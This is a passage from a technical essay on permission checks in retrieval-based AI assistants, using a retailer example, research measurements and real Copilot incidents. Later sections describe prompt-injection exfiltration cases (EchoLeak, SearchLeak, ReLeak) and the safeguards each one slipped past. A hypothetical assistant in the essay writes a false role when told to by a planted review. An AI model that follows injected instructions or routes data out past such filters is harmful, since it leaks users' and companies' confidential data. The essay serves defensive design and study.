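Here $N$ is the number of vectors and $s$ is the usual length of the candidate list. The constants $a$, $b'$ and $c$ depend on the hardware and data. The factor $\lambda$ is the number of vectors in the index divided by the number the user can read, rounded up. If a contractor can read one chunk in 200, a list of 50 candidates must grow to 10,000 to keep the same recall. Leo can read nearly all the chunks because most are reviews, so under this model he needs at most twice the usual list.

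Some newer indexes reduce this problem. Han and colleagues describe one that adds links between vectors with the same label, and another that gives each vector more neighbours so that the permitted vectors stay connected.

Row-level security puts the permission condition in the database itself. In PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, an administrator can attach a rule to a table:

```sql
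ALTER TABLE chunks ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY readers ON chunks FOR SELECT
USING (current_user = ANY (permitted_users));
```

PostgreSQL then applies the rule to every ordinary user's query on the table, so a developer who forgets the permission check in one query doesn't expose the memo.

Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, compared filtering in application code with a single PostgreSQL query that applied every condition. Their test collection had 50,000 documents belonging to 20 tenants, meaning customers or departments that share one system. Filtering in application code leaked another tenant's data on two of 1,000 queries, while filtering in PostgreSQL leaked none. For searches limited by tenant and category, filtering in PostgreSQL also cut the median time from 1.77 to 0.46 milliseconds.

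The researchers simulated the bugs that caused the 0.2%, so the figure doesn't estimate how often real systems leak. Their published query contains the permission conditions in its own `WHERE` clause, so a developer could leave them out of another query, even though the researchers argue that nobody can forget the filter in their design. A rule attached to the table removes that risk.

### Keeping separate indexes

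The retailer could also build a separate index for each group of readers. Leo's search would run on an index that contains only reviews, so it could not return the memo even if a filter failed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes this as the strongest isolation of the three designs.

The main drawback of giving every role its own index is duplication, because a chunk that $m$ roles may read is stored in $m$ indexes. People can also hold several roles at once. With $n$ roles there are $2^n-1$ possible combinations, or 1,023 for ten roles, and an index for each would be impractical. Separate indexes are even less practical when each memo has its own list of permitted readers, because every list might be different.

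Han and colleagues propose a compromise between saving storage and separating vectors by permission. Their method groups vectors that exactly the same roles may read. It then copies some groups into other indexes, which takes more storage but keeps forbidden vectors out, and merges others to save storage, although this mixes permitted and forbidden vectors. In their three-role example, full separation needs 1.5 times the original storage, and a layout with selected copies needs 1.2 times.

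At query time, the method first searches the indexes that contain only permitted vectors. The results show how close a vector must be to make the top $k$, so the method can stop searching the mixed indexes early, though these still need a permission filter. In tests with one role per query, the version that is faster to build ran 2.2 to 4.2 times as fast as SIEVE, an earlier design that also uses several indexes. Han and colleagues find that one shared index is more efficient when a user is allowed to read most of the collection.

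The table compares the designs for Leo's question.

| Design | Where the memo goes | Main cost | What an error could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter after the search | Into the application, which discards it | Missing results or many extra candidates | A filter bug sends the memo to the model |
| Filter inside the search | Nowhere; it stays in the database | Slower searches for people who may read little | A wrong condition returns the memo |
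| Separate indexes | Nowhere; Leo's index doesn't contain it | Duplicate storage and more indexes to maintain | A routing error searches the memo index |

A system can use more than one design. The worked example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* filters inside the search, then checks the results again, and keeps its most restricted documents in a separate index. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) describes schemes that build the separation into the vectors. They transform vectors differently for each policy, so that a question matches only documents under the same policy, and they rely less on permission fields during the search.

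### What leakage figures count

Arceo and Narsing set up three departments (finance, engineering and legal), each with 100 documents. They asked 300 questions in which a user from one department sought another's documents. Without a permission check, 98–100% of these questions returned at least one forbidden chunk. In a separate test with artificial vectors, 52% of queries leaked without the check. With the check, nothing leaked in either test.

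Zero leaks in 300 attempts would be modest evidence that a text classifier works, since its true leak rate could still be nearly 1%. A permission check has stronger support because it decides from recorded facts, so tests mainly confirm that the code implements the rule correctly. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* gives stronger confirmation than a 300-attempt test would. Searches without a permission check put forbidden items into 82% of 100,000 model inputs, while the designs with checks put none into 380,000. The researchers also introduced 71 deliberate faults into the code, and their tests caught all of them.

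Permission checks can also improve answers, because forbidden chunks otherwise take up places in the search results that permitted ones could fill. In the test with artificial vectors, the share of relevant chunks among the top five rose from 20% to 43% when Arceo and Narsing added the check. The complete check added about 19 milliseconds to a search, which is little compared with the three to seven seconds the model took to answer.

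Arceo and Narsing found no leakage when they tested filtering after the search. An experiment by Namboothiri seems to contradict this. Liu and colleagues report that filtering after the search exposed unauthorised material on 86.1% of queries in that experiment.

Namboothiri counted the forbidden chunks that the search fetched, whereas Arceo and Narsing counted only those that remained after filtering. If Leo's search fetches five forbidden chunks and the filter discards them all, Namboothiri would count an exposure, but Arceo and Narsing would count no leak.

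If the retailer is worried only about what Leo reads, the count after the filter is more useful. But if an intruder might get into the application or its logs, the count before the filter matters, because every forbidden chunk that leaves the database is a risk. Namboothiri favours authorization-first retrieval, in which the system checks permissions first and searches only the chunks the user is allowed to read.

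Neither count measures what appears in the answer. Namboothiri measured that separately with keyword matching and found leak rates of 41.3% and 29.5%. A working filter applied before the model ran should have prevented these leaks, so some restricted text presumably reached the model in those tests. Checking permissions first reduced all the rates to zero. A document a user is allowed to read can still contain details that don't belong in an answer. In another study in the survey, by Nutakki, a defence cut unauthorised material in the model's input to 0.00%, but 0.04% of answers still contained sensitive information.

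Most of these measurements come from artificial conditions. Arceo and Narsing used synthetic departments and documents, and Budigi and Sirigiri simulated the bugs and the split between databases. Arceo and Narsing say companies in telecommunications, finance and other industries use their framework, but they don't report leakage from those deployments. The experiments are much stronger evidence for the choice of design than for how often a company will leak data.

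### Why a document's wording makes no difference

Because $g$ doesn't take the text as an input, a sentence in the recall memo saying that all staff may read it has no effect, and Leo gains nothing by typing that he is a manager. Arceo and Narsing tested this with 90 questions that contained injection attempts, such as claims to have a different role. None retrieved forbidden documents when the permission check was on, and 62–80% did when it was off. With the check off, the rate for ordinary questions was higher, at 98–100%, so the injected wording evidently didn't cause the leaks. The search returned the most relevant documents, whoever owned them.

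Permission checks can fail if text the model reads influences the access decision. For example, an assistant might call a search function with the question and the user's role. If the model fills in the role, an instruction in a review it has read could cause it to write "manager". The server should take the role from the login and ignore anything the model writes about it. The same problem arises if a model infers a document's permissions from its text.

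Wording still affects which permitted documents rank highest. Everyone can still read a planted review, and *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that instructions in a document with low access requirements can still influence the model. Conversely, a content filter can't replace the permission check. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that detecting injections doesn't by itself stop people from extracting private information.

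### Permissions that are too broad

A permission check enforces the policy as written, including its mistakes. Suppose a manager once shared a folder of supplier prices with all staff to save time. Few people may have known that the folder existed. An assistant that searches everything an employee may read will find it in seconds, and the check will allow access because the employee has permission.

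The usual remedy is least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access its work requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that this is difficult for AI agents because their value comes from flexibility, which tempts developers to give them many tools and broad credentials at the start. It recommends limiting which tools an agent can see, allowing a tool only when the current step needs it, and restricting which records or recipients the agent may specify and how much data goes back to the model. An agent that delegates work should also pass on only the access the smaller task needs.

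Stricter limits can block legitimate work, so the same paper recommends that evaluations measure wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as prevented attacks. If Dana can't open a ticket she needs, she may ask a colleague for a password, which would make the policy less protective than it appears.

### Out-of-date copies of permissions

Many vector databases store a copy of each document's permissions with every chunk. If a memo has thirty chunks and its owner removes one reader, the system has to update thirty entries. A reorganisation that affects 500 such memos needs 15,000 updates. Until the updates finish, the search may use the old permissions.

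Budigi and Sirigiri measured an average gap of 3.54 milliseconds between updating a document's metadata and updating its vector in their simulated split system. Real gaps can be much longer. If the retailer copies permissions into the index once an hour, someone who loses access at 9:01 may still find the memo at 9:59. Their single-database design avoids the gap by changing the document, its vector and its permissions in one transaction, so a search gets either all the old values or all the new ones. A company with separate systems can instead check current permissions after the search, before any text reaches the model.

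Copies also survive in other places. A conversation may still contain a memo that the user has since lost permission to read, so Arceo and Narsing recommend checking permissions again at every turn. Liu and colleagues describe a study in which vectors marked as deleted remained in an HNSW index. Until someone rebuilt the index, an attacker with access to the stored vectors could partly reconstruct the text.

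Some permission records are wrong from the start, so a check can apply its rule correctly and still give the wrong result. According to the survey, defences for systems that follow links between records remained vulnerable when 5–10% of the documents' labels were randomly incorrect.

### Shared service accounts

Applications often connect to a database through one service account with access to everything. The PostgreSQL rule above would then give the same result for every employee, because `current_user` would be the assistant's account, not Leo's. If that account owns the table, PostgreSQL normally doesn't apply the rule.

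The assistant is then a confused deputy, because Leo, who can't read the memo, can ask the assistant to read it for him. Arceo and Narsing identify the same weakness in agents that call tools with their own credentials. To avoid it, the server has to pass the user's verified identity with every request, and the database or tool has to use that identity to decide whether to allow access.

A service account with broad access also makes any bug in the application more serious. If the assistant's account can read only reviews and tickets, a failed check can't expose the memos.

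### Side channels

A side channel reveals information through something other than the answer itself, such as how long the answer takes. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (Espiritu and Cash, USENIX Security 2026) presents new side-channel attacks on databases that run a query over all the data and then remove the results that the user may not see. The attacker is a legitimate user with limited permissions, and the filter works as intended.

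Hidden data can still affect what the user observes. In PostgreSQL, a query may take slightly longer when it matches hidden rows. In Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, two text-search systems, the relevance scores of permitted documents can depend on words in hidden ones. Earlier researchers had used such differences to test whether a guessed value was present. Espiritu and Cash showed that users who can write flexible queries can combine these differences to recover whole records or the approximate text of documents. They conclude that filtering after the query is a fundamentally flawed way to protect data in such systems.

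This result weakens the claim by Budigi and Sirigiri that leakage is impossible when PostgreSQL enforces the filter. Forbidden rows don't appear in the results, but PostgreSQL sometimes evaluates a user's conditions on them before applying the permission rule, because that makes the query faster. Forcing it to apply the rule first prevents this leak, but it then often has to scan the whole table.

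The retailer's risk depends on what its staff can observe. Espiritu and Cash note that an application's users can make only the kinds of query it allows. Leo types questions in ordinary language and doesn't see relevance scores, and the seconds the model takes to answer probably hide small differences in search time. An analyst who can query the database directly, or an intruder who takes over the application, has a much better chance than Leo.

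Permissions on each row can't fully prevent this while public and secret text share an index. The retailer has far fewer memos than reviews, so it is practical to keep the memos in a separate index that Leo's searches don't use. The memos then have no effect on his relevance scores and little or none on his search times.

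## Sensitivity labels, assigned by people or guessed by a model

Before the retailer can keep its restricted memos in a separate index, it has to decide which documents are restricted. Companies usually record this with a sensitivity label, such as "public", "internal" or "restricted". A manager can choose the label when she files a memo, or a model can guess it from the memo's text. A chosen label and a guessed one look identical in the database, and the same code may act on both.

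The manager's label is one of the recorded facts that access control relies on. The model's label is a content-based judgement, because the model computes it from the text $x$. If code then applies a strict rule to that label, the decision becomes

$$d=g(\text{subject},\ f(x),\ \text{operation},\ \text{policy})$$

The rule may be exact, but the memo's wording can still change the outcome through $f$.

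### Three tests for a label

A developer can find out which kind of label a system has by asking who can set the label, who can change it, and what enforces it. The table applies these questions to some labels the retailer might use.

| Label | Who sets it | Who can change it | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Restricted", recorded in the document system | The memo's owner | The owner and named administrators | Search code |
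| "Restricted", for every file in the recall team's folder | Code that checks the folder | Anyone allowed to move the file | Search code |
| "Restricted", guessed from the text | A model | Anyone who can edit the text | Search code |
| "Confidential", typed at the top of the memo | Whoever writes the memo | Anyone who can edit the text | Nothing |

The folder rule is automatic, but it is still access control because it doesn't depend on a document's wording. The typed heading is not access control, even though a person wrote it. It might influence a model's output, but no code would stop the model from quoting the memo.

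### A model that guesses who may ask

*ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could enforce roles from plain-language descriptions. The test used 603 spells from the game Dungeons & Dragons in place of company files, each tagged with the character classes that may use it. If a user with the Wizard role asks about a healing spell tagged for Clerics and Paladins, the system should refuse.

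ARBITER's model first guesses which roles might ask the user's question, and the system checks whether the user's role is among them. After the system drafts an answer, the model also judges whether the answer suits that role. The comparison system, a static filter, checks whether the user's role is among the spell's tags. Both systems use a recorded user role, but ARBITER guesses what that role allows.

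The researchers asked 389 questions, of which the system should have blocked 261 and answered 128. They measured precision $P$, the share of blocked questions that deserved blocking, and recall $R$, the share of forbidden questions that the system blocked. The formula for F1 is

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-14B, the best of four models. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

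| | ARBITER | Static filter |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85% | 91% |
| Precision | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Recall | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| F1 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Forbidden questions that got through | about 23 of 261 | about 5 of 261 |
| Permitted questions blocked | about 35 of 128 | about 32 of 128 |

ARBITER let through several times as many forbidden questions as the static filter, although their F1 scores were close. F1 doesn't reflect this difference because it gives the two kinds of error equal weight. A filter with a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.87 would have the same F1 as ARBITER and let through about 34 forbidden questions. With the other three models, ARBITER's F1 was 0.83–0.87 and the static filter's was 0.93–0.94.

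The static filter's errors came from other parts of the system. Sometimes the search missed the relevant spell, so a permitted question got no proper answer. Other times the answering model described a forbidden spell from memory, because Dungeons & Dragons was in its training data. A static filter would probably do better with private documents like the retailer's recall memo than in this test, because they presumably aren't in any model's training data.

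ARBITER's advantage is that an administrator can change a role by rewriting its description, and nobody has to train a classifier. But Lorenzo and colleagues accept that the remaining gap may be too large for classified or highly regulated material. They tested only direct questions, indirect ones and unclear cases, so the results don't show how ARBITER would handle a user who tried to manipulate it.

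### When the text lacks the deciding fact

Even a better model can't always label text correctly, because the text may not contain the fact that makes it sensitive. Byun, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Multifaceted-RAG for Enterprise*, trained a small model to filter confidential questions in the Korean car industry. If the filter classifies an engineer's question as safe, the system may send it to an outside company's language model. Otherwise the question stays inside the company.

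The filter caught 100 of the 101 sensitive questions that named a vehicle project. When the researchers added 90 sensitive questions that named no project, recall over the whole set fell to 74.35%, which means the filter caught only 42 of the 90. One example asks why a bracket has to move, which reveals a design weakness without any obvious sign that the subject is secret.

A human expert had only slightly better recall on the same set, at 76.44%, but wrongly flagged about 11 of the 103 safe questions, compared with the filter's 3. Someone who labels a text using only its wording also makes a content-based judgement. The engineer in charge of a project can do better because she knows facts the text leaves out, such as whether the design is already public.

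In both systems, the filter judges text written by the person whose access it controls. If Leo's first question is blocked, he can reword it. The engineers' questions show that ordinary differences in wording cause many misses, even when nobody is trying to get past the filter.

### Labelling documents automatically

Guessing labels for documents carries a different risk, mainly that of accidental mislabelling. Whoever writes a secret memo usually wants it to stay secret and has no reason to mislead the classifier. The exceptions are texts with several authors, such as a memo that quotes a customer's email.

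*Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG* (Thornton, 2026) assigned sensitivity labels to 50,000 emails from the Enron archive by keyword matching. Markers of legal privilege, shared passwords and strategy memos made an email "restricted", and deal negotiations or board communications made it "confidential". This labelled 92% of the emails "public" and 0.7% "restricted".

Labelling emails by keyword is reasonable in an experiment. In a company, however, a sensitive email without any of the keywords would get a "public" label, and every later permission check would release it even if the check worked correctly.

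Automatic labels are safer if they can only add restrictions. Suppose the retailer numbers its labels from 0 for public to 3 for restricted and uses

$$\ell=\max(\ell_{\text{assigned}},\ \ell_{\text{guessed}})$$

A model that underestimates a memo's sensitivity then can't lower the label the memo's owner chose. If it overestimates, some staff lose access until a person corrects the label. This protection covers only documents that people have already labelled, so the retailer also needs a cautious default for the rest.

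### Wrong and missing labels

Assigned labels can be wrong too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* rates filtering on stored labels as adequate only if the company can assure their integrity. Thornton tested what happens when it can't, using systems that follow shared names, such as a supplier's, from one record to another. Each record had a sensitivity label and a tenant mark that named its owner. The check released record $v$ to user $u$ only if

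$$\text{tenant}_v=\text{tenant}_u\ \wedge\ \text{sensitivity}_v\le\text{clearance}_u$$

Thornton randomly changed the sensitivity labels on up to 5% of records and measured no leakage. In another test, an attacker added records with forged tenant marks, at rates of up to 10%, and again nothing leaked. These results contradict Liu and colleagues' statement that such errors leave the defences vulnerable.

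The results are still weaker evidence than they appear. Thornton explains that the tenant mark provided most of the protection and that the random errors left it unchanged. That explains why other tenants' records stayed hidden, but not why the errors exposed nothing within the user's own tenant. If an error marks a confidential record there as public, the record meets both conditions and the check releases it. The test may have used the corrupted labels to decide which releases were leaks, in which case it would have missed these.

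The forged marks were also only on the attacker's own records, so they didn't unlock anyone else's. Thornton warns that an attacker who could forge marks more selectively might bypass the check. The defence therefore requires the system, rather than the person uploading a document, to choose its labels. Thornton also suggests signing labels cryptographically, so that software can detect later changes, and regularly checking labels against authoritative records.

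In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, a permission filter blocked forbidden documents when the labels were complete. When 12.5% of the labels were missing and the filter treated unlabelled documents as permitted (a fail-open policy), the models again copied protected passages word for word in 9.4–12.5% of cases.

If the retailer had 300 restricted memos and the same share lacked labels, a fail-open policy would expose about 38 of them to everyone, while a fail-closed policy would hide them. Staff who needed a hidden memo would probably complain, which would help the retailer find the missing label, but few people would report having too much access.

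### The Copilot labelling fault

Even a correct label protects a document only if software acts on it. Some labels only mark a document, for example with a header that reminds people to be careful. Others trigger a policy, which a separate program enforces by checking the label and blocking certain actions. A label can also make software encrypt the document, so that even a program that ignores the label can't read the text unless it can decrypt it. Encryption may not stop an assistant that opens files with an authorised user's rights.

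Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents. Companies can set a data loss prevention policy, a rule about how software may handle sensitive material, to stop Copilot from processing anything labelled "Confidential". According to Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), customers reported on 21 January 2026 that Copilot Chat was using labelled emails despite such a policy.

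Microsoft's advisory of 3 February (CW1226324) attributed the problem to a "code issue" in the handling of the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Emails in other folders didn't appear to be affected. The problem was a programming fault, not an attack, and didn't depend on the wording of the emails.

Microsoft began releasing a fix in early February. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* (2026) reports that the fix was still incomplete in mid-February and that Microsoft hadn't disclosed how many organisations were affected.

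Microsoft said that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see" (Underhill, 2026, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*). In the same statement, the company said its access controls had remained intact but conceded that Copilot should have excluded the protected content (Windows Report, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*). A BBC report republished by Ada Derana quotes Microsoft as saying that the user had written the emails. That makes the company's account plausible, since people can normally read their own drafts and sent messages.

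TechRepublic's comment on the labels and policies, that "none of it mattered", is fair for the exclusion policy in those two folders, but the permission checks evidently still worked. A company may have good reasons to keep an email away from an AI system even when the user can read it, and the safeguard failed to do that.

An exclusion policy matters most when permissions are too broad. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) quotes security experts who are concerned about how much Copilot users already have permission to see. A manager at the retailer once shared supplier prices with all staff. If the retailer labelled those prices "Confidential", only a working exclusion policy would keep them out of Copilot's answers.

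Office 365 IT Pros tested the policy after the fix by sending a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny" and asking Copilot about the project. Copilot withheld the email's contents but replied that it had found an internal reference to the project. A reply like this can reveal that a secret project exists.

### How these failures differ from persuasion

The Copilot fault let labelled emails through because of the folder they were in. A tester could have found it by putting one labelled email in each folder and asking Copilot about each one. Office 365 IT Pros point out that Sent Items was an obvious folder to check. Once the code is correct, rewording an email can't bring the fault back. People can also find and correct wrong labels by comparing them with other records.

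A classifier that injected text has misled is harder to repair than a coding fault, because the attacker can keep trying new wordings. But a coding fault can affect every customer of a service at once without any attacker, while an attacker usually has to get planted text to each model they want to influence. An attacker who learns of a fault may also be able to exploit it until it is fixed. So even code that injected text can't influence needs testing after every change.

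Microsoft plans to add a rule to the same policy tool to stop Copilot from processing emails from outside the organisation, with general release due to begin in June 2027. The rule depends on the sender, so nobody has to label the emails, but it also stops Copilot from using legitimate emails from customers and suppliers.

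## Why permission to read does not stop an injected instruction

An assistant can leak a memo even when every label, permission and line of code is correct. Ruth, who manages the retailer's support team, has permission to read all support tickets, and the recall memo's owner has given her access to it. She asks the assistant to summarise this week's tickets about the kettle and to check whether the planned recall covers the fault. The search returns the memo and six tickets, one of which contains an instruction that a stranger planted. If the model follows it, the assistant emails the memo to the stranger.

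As in the earlier example of Dana and the recall memo, every permission check passes. Ruth is allowed to read the ticket, read the memo and send email, and her job requires all three. But the code never checks whether the stranger is allowed to have the memo sent, because every request comes from Ruth's session.

### The confused deputy

The problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into executable form, and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write files in a system directory so that it could record usage statistics. That directory also held the billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging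 output, and the compiler overwrote it.

The operating system had correctly checked that the compiler could write there. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's "authority stemming from two sources", the customer and the company. The compiler could not indicate which authority it was using for which file. Banning certain file names would have been a poor fix, because the directory held other sensitive files and some users had good reasons to write to it. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

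Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The customer passes the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing the file's name. A customer who has no capability for the billing file cannot pass one. The compiler has its own capability for the statistics file and uses it only for statistics.

Capabilities are harder to apply to Ruth's assistant than to the compiler. A programmer had written the compiler's statistics and debugging output as separate steps, so the code could use a different capability for each. A language model processes Ruth's question and the stranger's ticket as one sequence, and nobody can tell from a tool call which one led to it. If the assistant holds a capability for sending email, the ticket can influence how the model uses it.

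The missing check therefore concerns everyone whose text could have influenced an action. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, make a similar connection formally, by defining freedom from such attacks and relating it to the integrity of information flow. If $A$ is the set of people whose text could have influenced an action, and $g$ is the access function as before, a cautious rule is

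$$\text{permit}(\text{action})\iff g(a,\text{action},\text{policy})=\text{permit}\ \text{ for every } a\in A$$

For the email with the memo, $A$ includes Ruth and the six customers. None of the customers is allowed to read the memo, so the code blocks the email. It would also block the email if none of the six tickets contained an injected instruction, so the rule prevents a lot of legitimate work.

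### EchoLeak

Researchers at Aim Security found this weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant whose labelling fault let it use confidential emails, and named the flaw EchoLeak. They spent about three months working out how Copilot operates, according to Fortune (2025).

According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Aim built a working demonstration in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. Microsoft started on a fix in the spring, completed it on its own servers in May, and published an advisory on 11 June under the catalogue number CVE-2025-32711. Customers didn't have to install anything.

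The attacker only had to send an employee an email. If the employee later used Copilot for ordinary work and its search retrieved the email, the text planted in it could cause internal data to reach the attacker. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything.

Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, reports that Copilot could search the employee's mailbox, OneDrive storage, Office files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chats. The employee was entitled to read all of this, so permission checks would not have blocked Copilot from retrieving it. The attack could expose only what was in the model's context at the time, such as retrieved documents and the chat history, but the attacker could ask for the most sensitive item there without knowing what it was.

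Several safeguards failed:

- A classifier that looks for injected instructions didn't flag the email.
- A filter that removes outside links from answers missed some of them.
- A browser rule limited the sites from which Copilot's page could load images, but the approved list still left a way out.
- Copilot normally refers to the sources of an answer, but the planted text could suppress the reference to the email.

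The classifier failed because the email read like a message to its human recipient. Ravia considers such emails inherently difficult, though not impossible, to detect, and adds that good training data is scarce. The browser rule failed because its list of approved sites was too broad.

None of these safeguards checked whether an outside sender should have any influence over internal files. Ravia calls this failure an "LLM scope violation" and compares it to a low-privilege program using a more privileged one to reach protected data. This is Hardy's confused deputy problem, except that the outsider supplies an email instead of a file name.

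Microsoft gave EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while its score in the US National Vulnerability Database is 7.5. Both scores include a high rating for loss of confidentiality. Microsoft also judged that there was a small loss of integrity and that the damage extended beyond the vulnerable component, neither of which is included in the database's score (GCVE, 2025).

Nobody has reported a real theft through EchoLeak. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recorded no exploitation, and according to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers, and Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists fourteen earlier data-theft demonstrations against commercial AI products, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. Reddy and Gujral therefore overstate the difference when they describe earlier prompt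 injection attacks as largely theoretical. EchoLeak stood out because the victim didn't have to do anything unusual.

### SearchLeak and ReLeak

A year later, *SearchLeak* (2026), published on 15 June by the security company Varonis, described another flaw in the same product, this time in Copilot Enterprise Search. The injected instruction was in a web link, not in a retrieved document, and the employee had to click the link once. The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so tools that block suspicious links were unlikely to stop it. Copilot then searched with the employee's full permissions, which covered emails, meetings and company files. Two further safeguards, on the formatting of answers and on contact with outside sites, failed to stop the search results from leaking.

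A filter on retrieved documents wouldn't have caught SearchLeak, because nobody planted a document. The login correctly identified the employee but couldn't show that someone else had written the request.

Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) labels the flaw critical but scores it at only 6.5. The US database gives EchoLeak 7.5, and the underlying ratings differ only in that Microsoft's flaw requires a click, which accounts for the one-point gap. Microsoft's record, dated 4 June, lists the flaw as fixed and not exploited, and Varonis doesn't mention any exploitation in the wild either.

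On 3 December 2026, Simonovich disclosed three more ways to steal data from Copilot by email without the user clicking anything, in *ReLeak* (2026). Simonovich works at Cato AI Labs, formerly Aim's research department. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed all three between 17 September and 15 November and that Cato knew of no real attacks. A documented block on outgoing traffic had failed.

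These cases don't show how often criminals steal data this way. No such thefts are known, which is mildly reassuring, but one could be hard to notice. Reddy and Gujral point out that an EchoLeak victim would have seen at most what looked like a broken link or image. The cases are better evidence of how well repairs work. Microsoft closed each route, but researchers kept finding others, presumably because Copilot still combined outside text with internal data.

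### The lethal trifecta

An attacker can steal data from an assistant that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, but each removal has a drawback, which the table shows for Ruth's question.

| What the retailer removes | What Ruth loses | What a planted instruction could still do |
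|---|---|---|
| Private data, including memos and customers' details | The comparison with the recall and most of the summary | Distort the answer or send misleading emails |
| Untrusted content, including tickets, reviews and outside email | The whole answer, since her question is about what customers wrote | Nothing, unless a trusted document quotes a customer |
| Outside communication, including email, web requests and outside links | The convenience of sending the answer directly | Distort the answer |

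Tickets are untrusted content, but they also count as private data because they contain names, addresses and order details. If the retailer removed only the memos, a planted ticket could still expose other customers' data.

Outside communication is the easiest element for Ruth to give up, because she can copy the answer into an email herself. A colleague who uses the assistant to reply to customers would find it the hardest to give up. Outside communication is also hard to remove completely. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot couldn't send emails on its own, yet EchoLeak still got data out through the way its answer was displayed. Willison therefore counts anything that can make a web request as outside communication, including loading an image or offering a link for the user to click.

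Product makers have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the route through which data could leave. That doesn't help people who connect tools from different suppliers on their own. Each tool may be reasonably safe alone, but together they can have all three elements, and no single supplier is responsible for the combination. Sometimes one tool has all three. GitHub's official connector for AI assistants could read public comments from strangers, read private code and publish changes.

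Willison is sceptical of products that claim to detect 95% of attacks, and he advises people who combine tools to avoid the trifecta altogether. This advice is sound for data theft, but it doesn't cover other kinds of damage. If the assistant could cancel orders, a planted ticket could do harm without using private data or sending anything outside.

### Control over writing

The retailer could also keep hostile text out of the documents the system retrieves from. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* notes that an attacker can poison a RAG system without access to the model's internals, but needs a way to add text to its knowledge base. If only named employees can add text, a stranger can't begin such an attack.

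This restriction suits the kettle's service manual. Suppose two technical writers maintain the manual and an engineer approves each revision. At half an hour each, approving twenty revisions a year takes ten hours. To plant an instruction, a stranger would have to take over a writer's account or get a writer to paste in outside text, and then get the change past the engineer.

The same procedure fails for support tickets. If the retailer receives 3,000 a week and a person spends two minutes on each, approval takes 100 hours a week. That person would also be judging wording, and would miss text that is in the file but invisible on the page, like the hidden sixth problem in Howard's algebra quiz. The retailer can't restrict who may write either, because a ticket system exists to let customers write to the company. Email, reviews and the open web are also useful because outsiders can write in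 them. The retailer can require a login or block a known spammer, but it can't limit reviews to authors it trusts and still learn what customers in general think.

Kenneth Biba, a researcher at the MITRE Corporation, worked out a general rule for such cases in the 1970s. Data of low integrity must not influence data of high integrity. In the strict version, every program $s$ and every object $o$ has an integrity level $i$, and the system enforces two conditions:

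$$s\ \text{may read}\ o\ \text{only if}\ i(o)\ge i(s)$$
$$s\ \text{may write}\ o\ \text{only if}\ i(o)\le i(s)$$

Suppose the manual is at level 2, staff notes are at level 1 and tickets are at level 0. An assistant at level 2 may edit the manual but may not read tickets. An assistant at level 0 may read everything but may not edit the manual or the notes. Ruth's permission to read a ticket doesn't change this, because read permissions protect the customer's privacy, while Biba's rule protects whatever the ticket might influence.

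Biba also described a more flexible version, in which a program may read anything but drops to the level of the least trustworthy text it has read:

$$i(s)\leftarrow\min\bigl(i(s),\,i(o)\bigr)$$

Ruth's assistant could then start at level 2, but it would fall to level 0 when it read the first ticket and stay there for the rest of the session. It could still give her a summary but couldn't add a warning to the manual, even if all the tickets were genuine and the warning was urgent.

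Biba's rule doesn't prevent leaks by itself, because it restricts influence, not disclosure. A level 0 assistant may still write to level 0 destinations, including a stranger's inbox. To protect the memo, the retailer would have to treat sending company email as a high-integrity action, or add a secrecy rule that stops any session containing the memo from sending text outside.

David C, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends a similar idea from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A customer can't send email from the company's account, so after reading a customer's ticket the assistant couldn't either. But the memo might already be in the model's context by then, and the assistant could still post a public review, as a customer can. The code would also need to keep the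 memo out of the session or block every way the assistant could send it out.

Both versions are crude because one ticket restricts the whole session. The newer designs CaMeL and FIDES track individual pieces of data instead, so the assistant can keep more of its abilities.

### Why SQL injection is a misleading comparison

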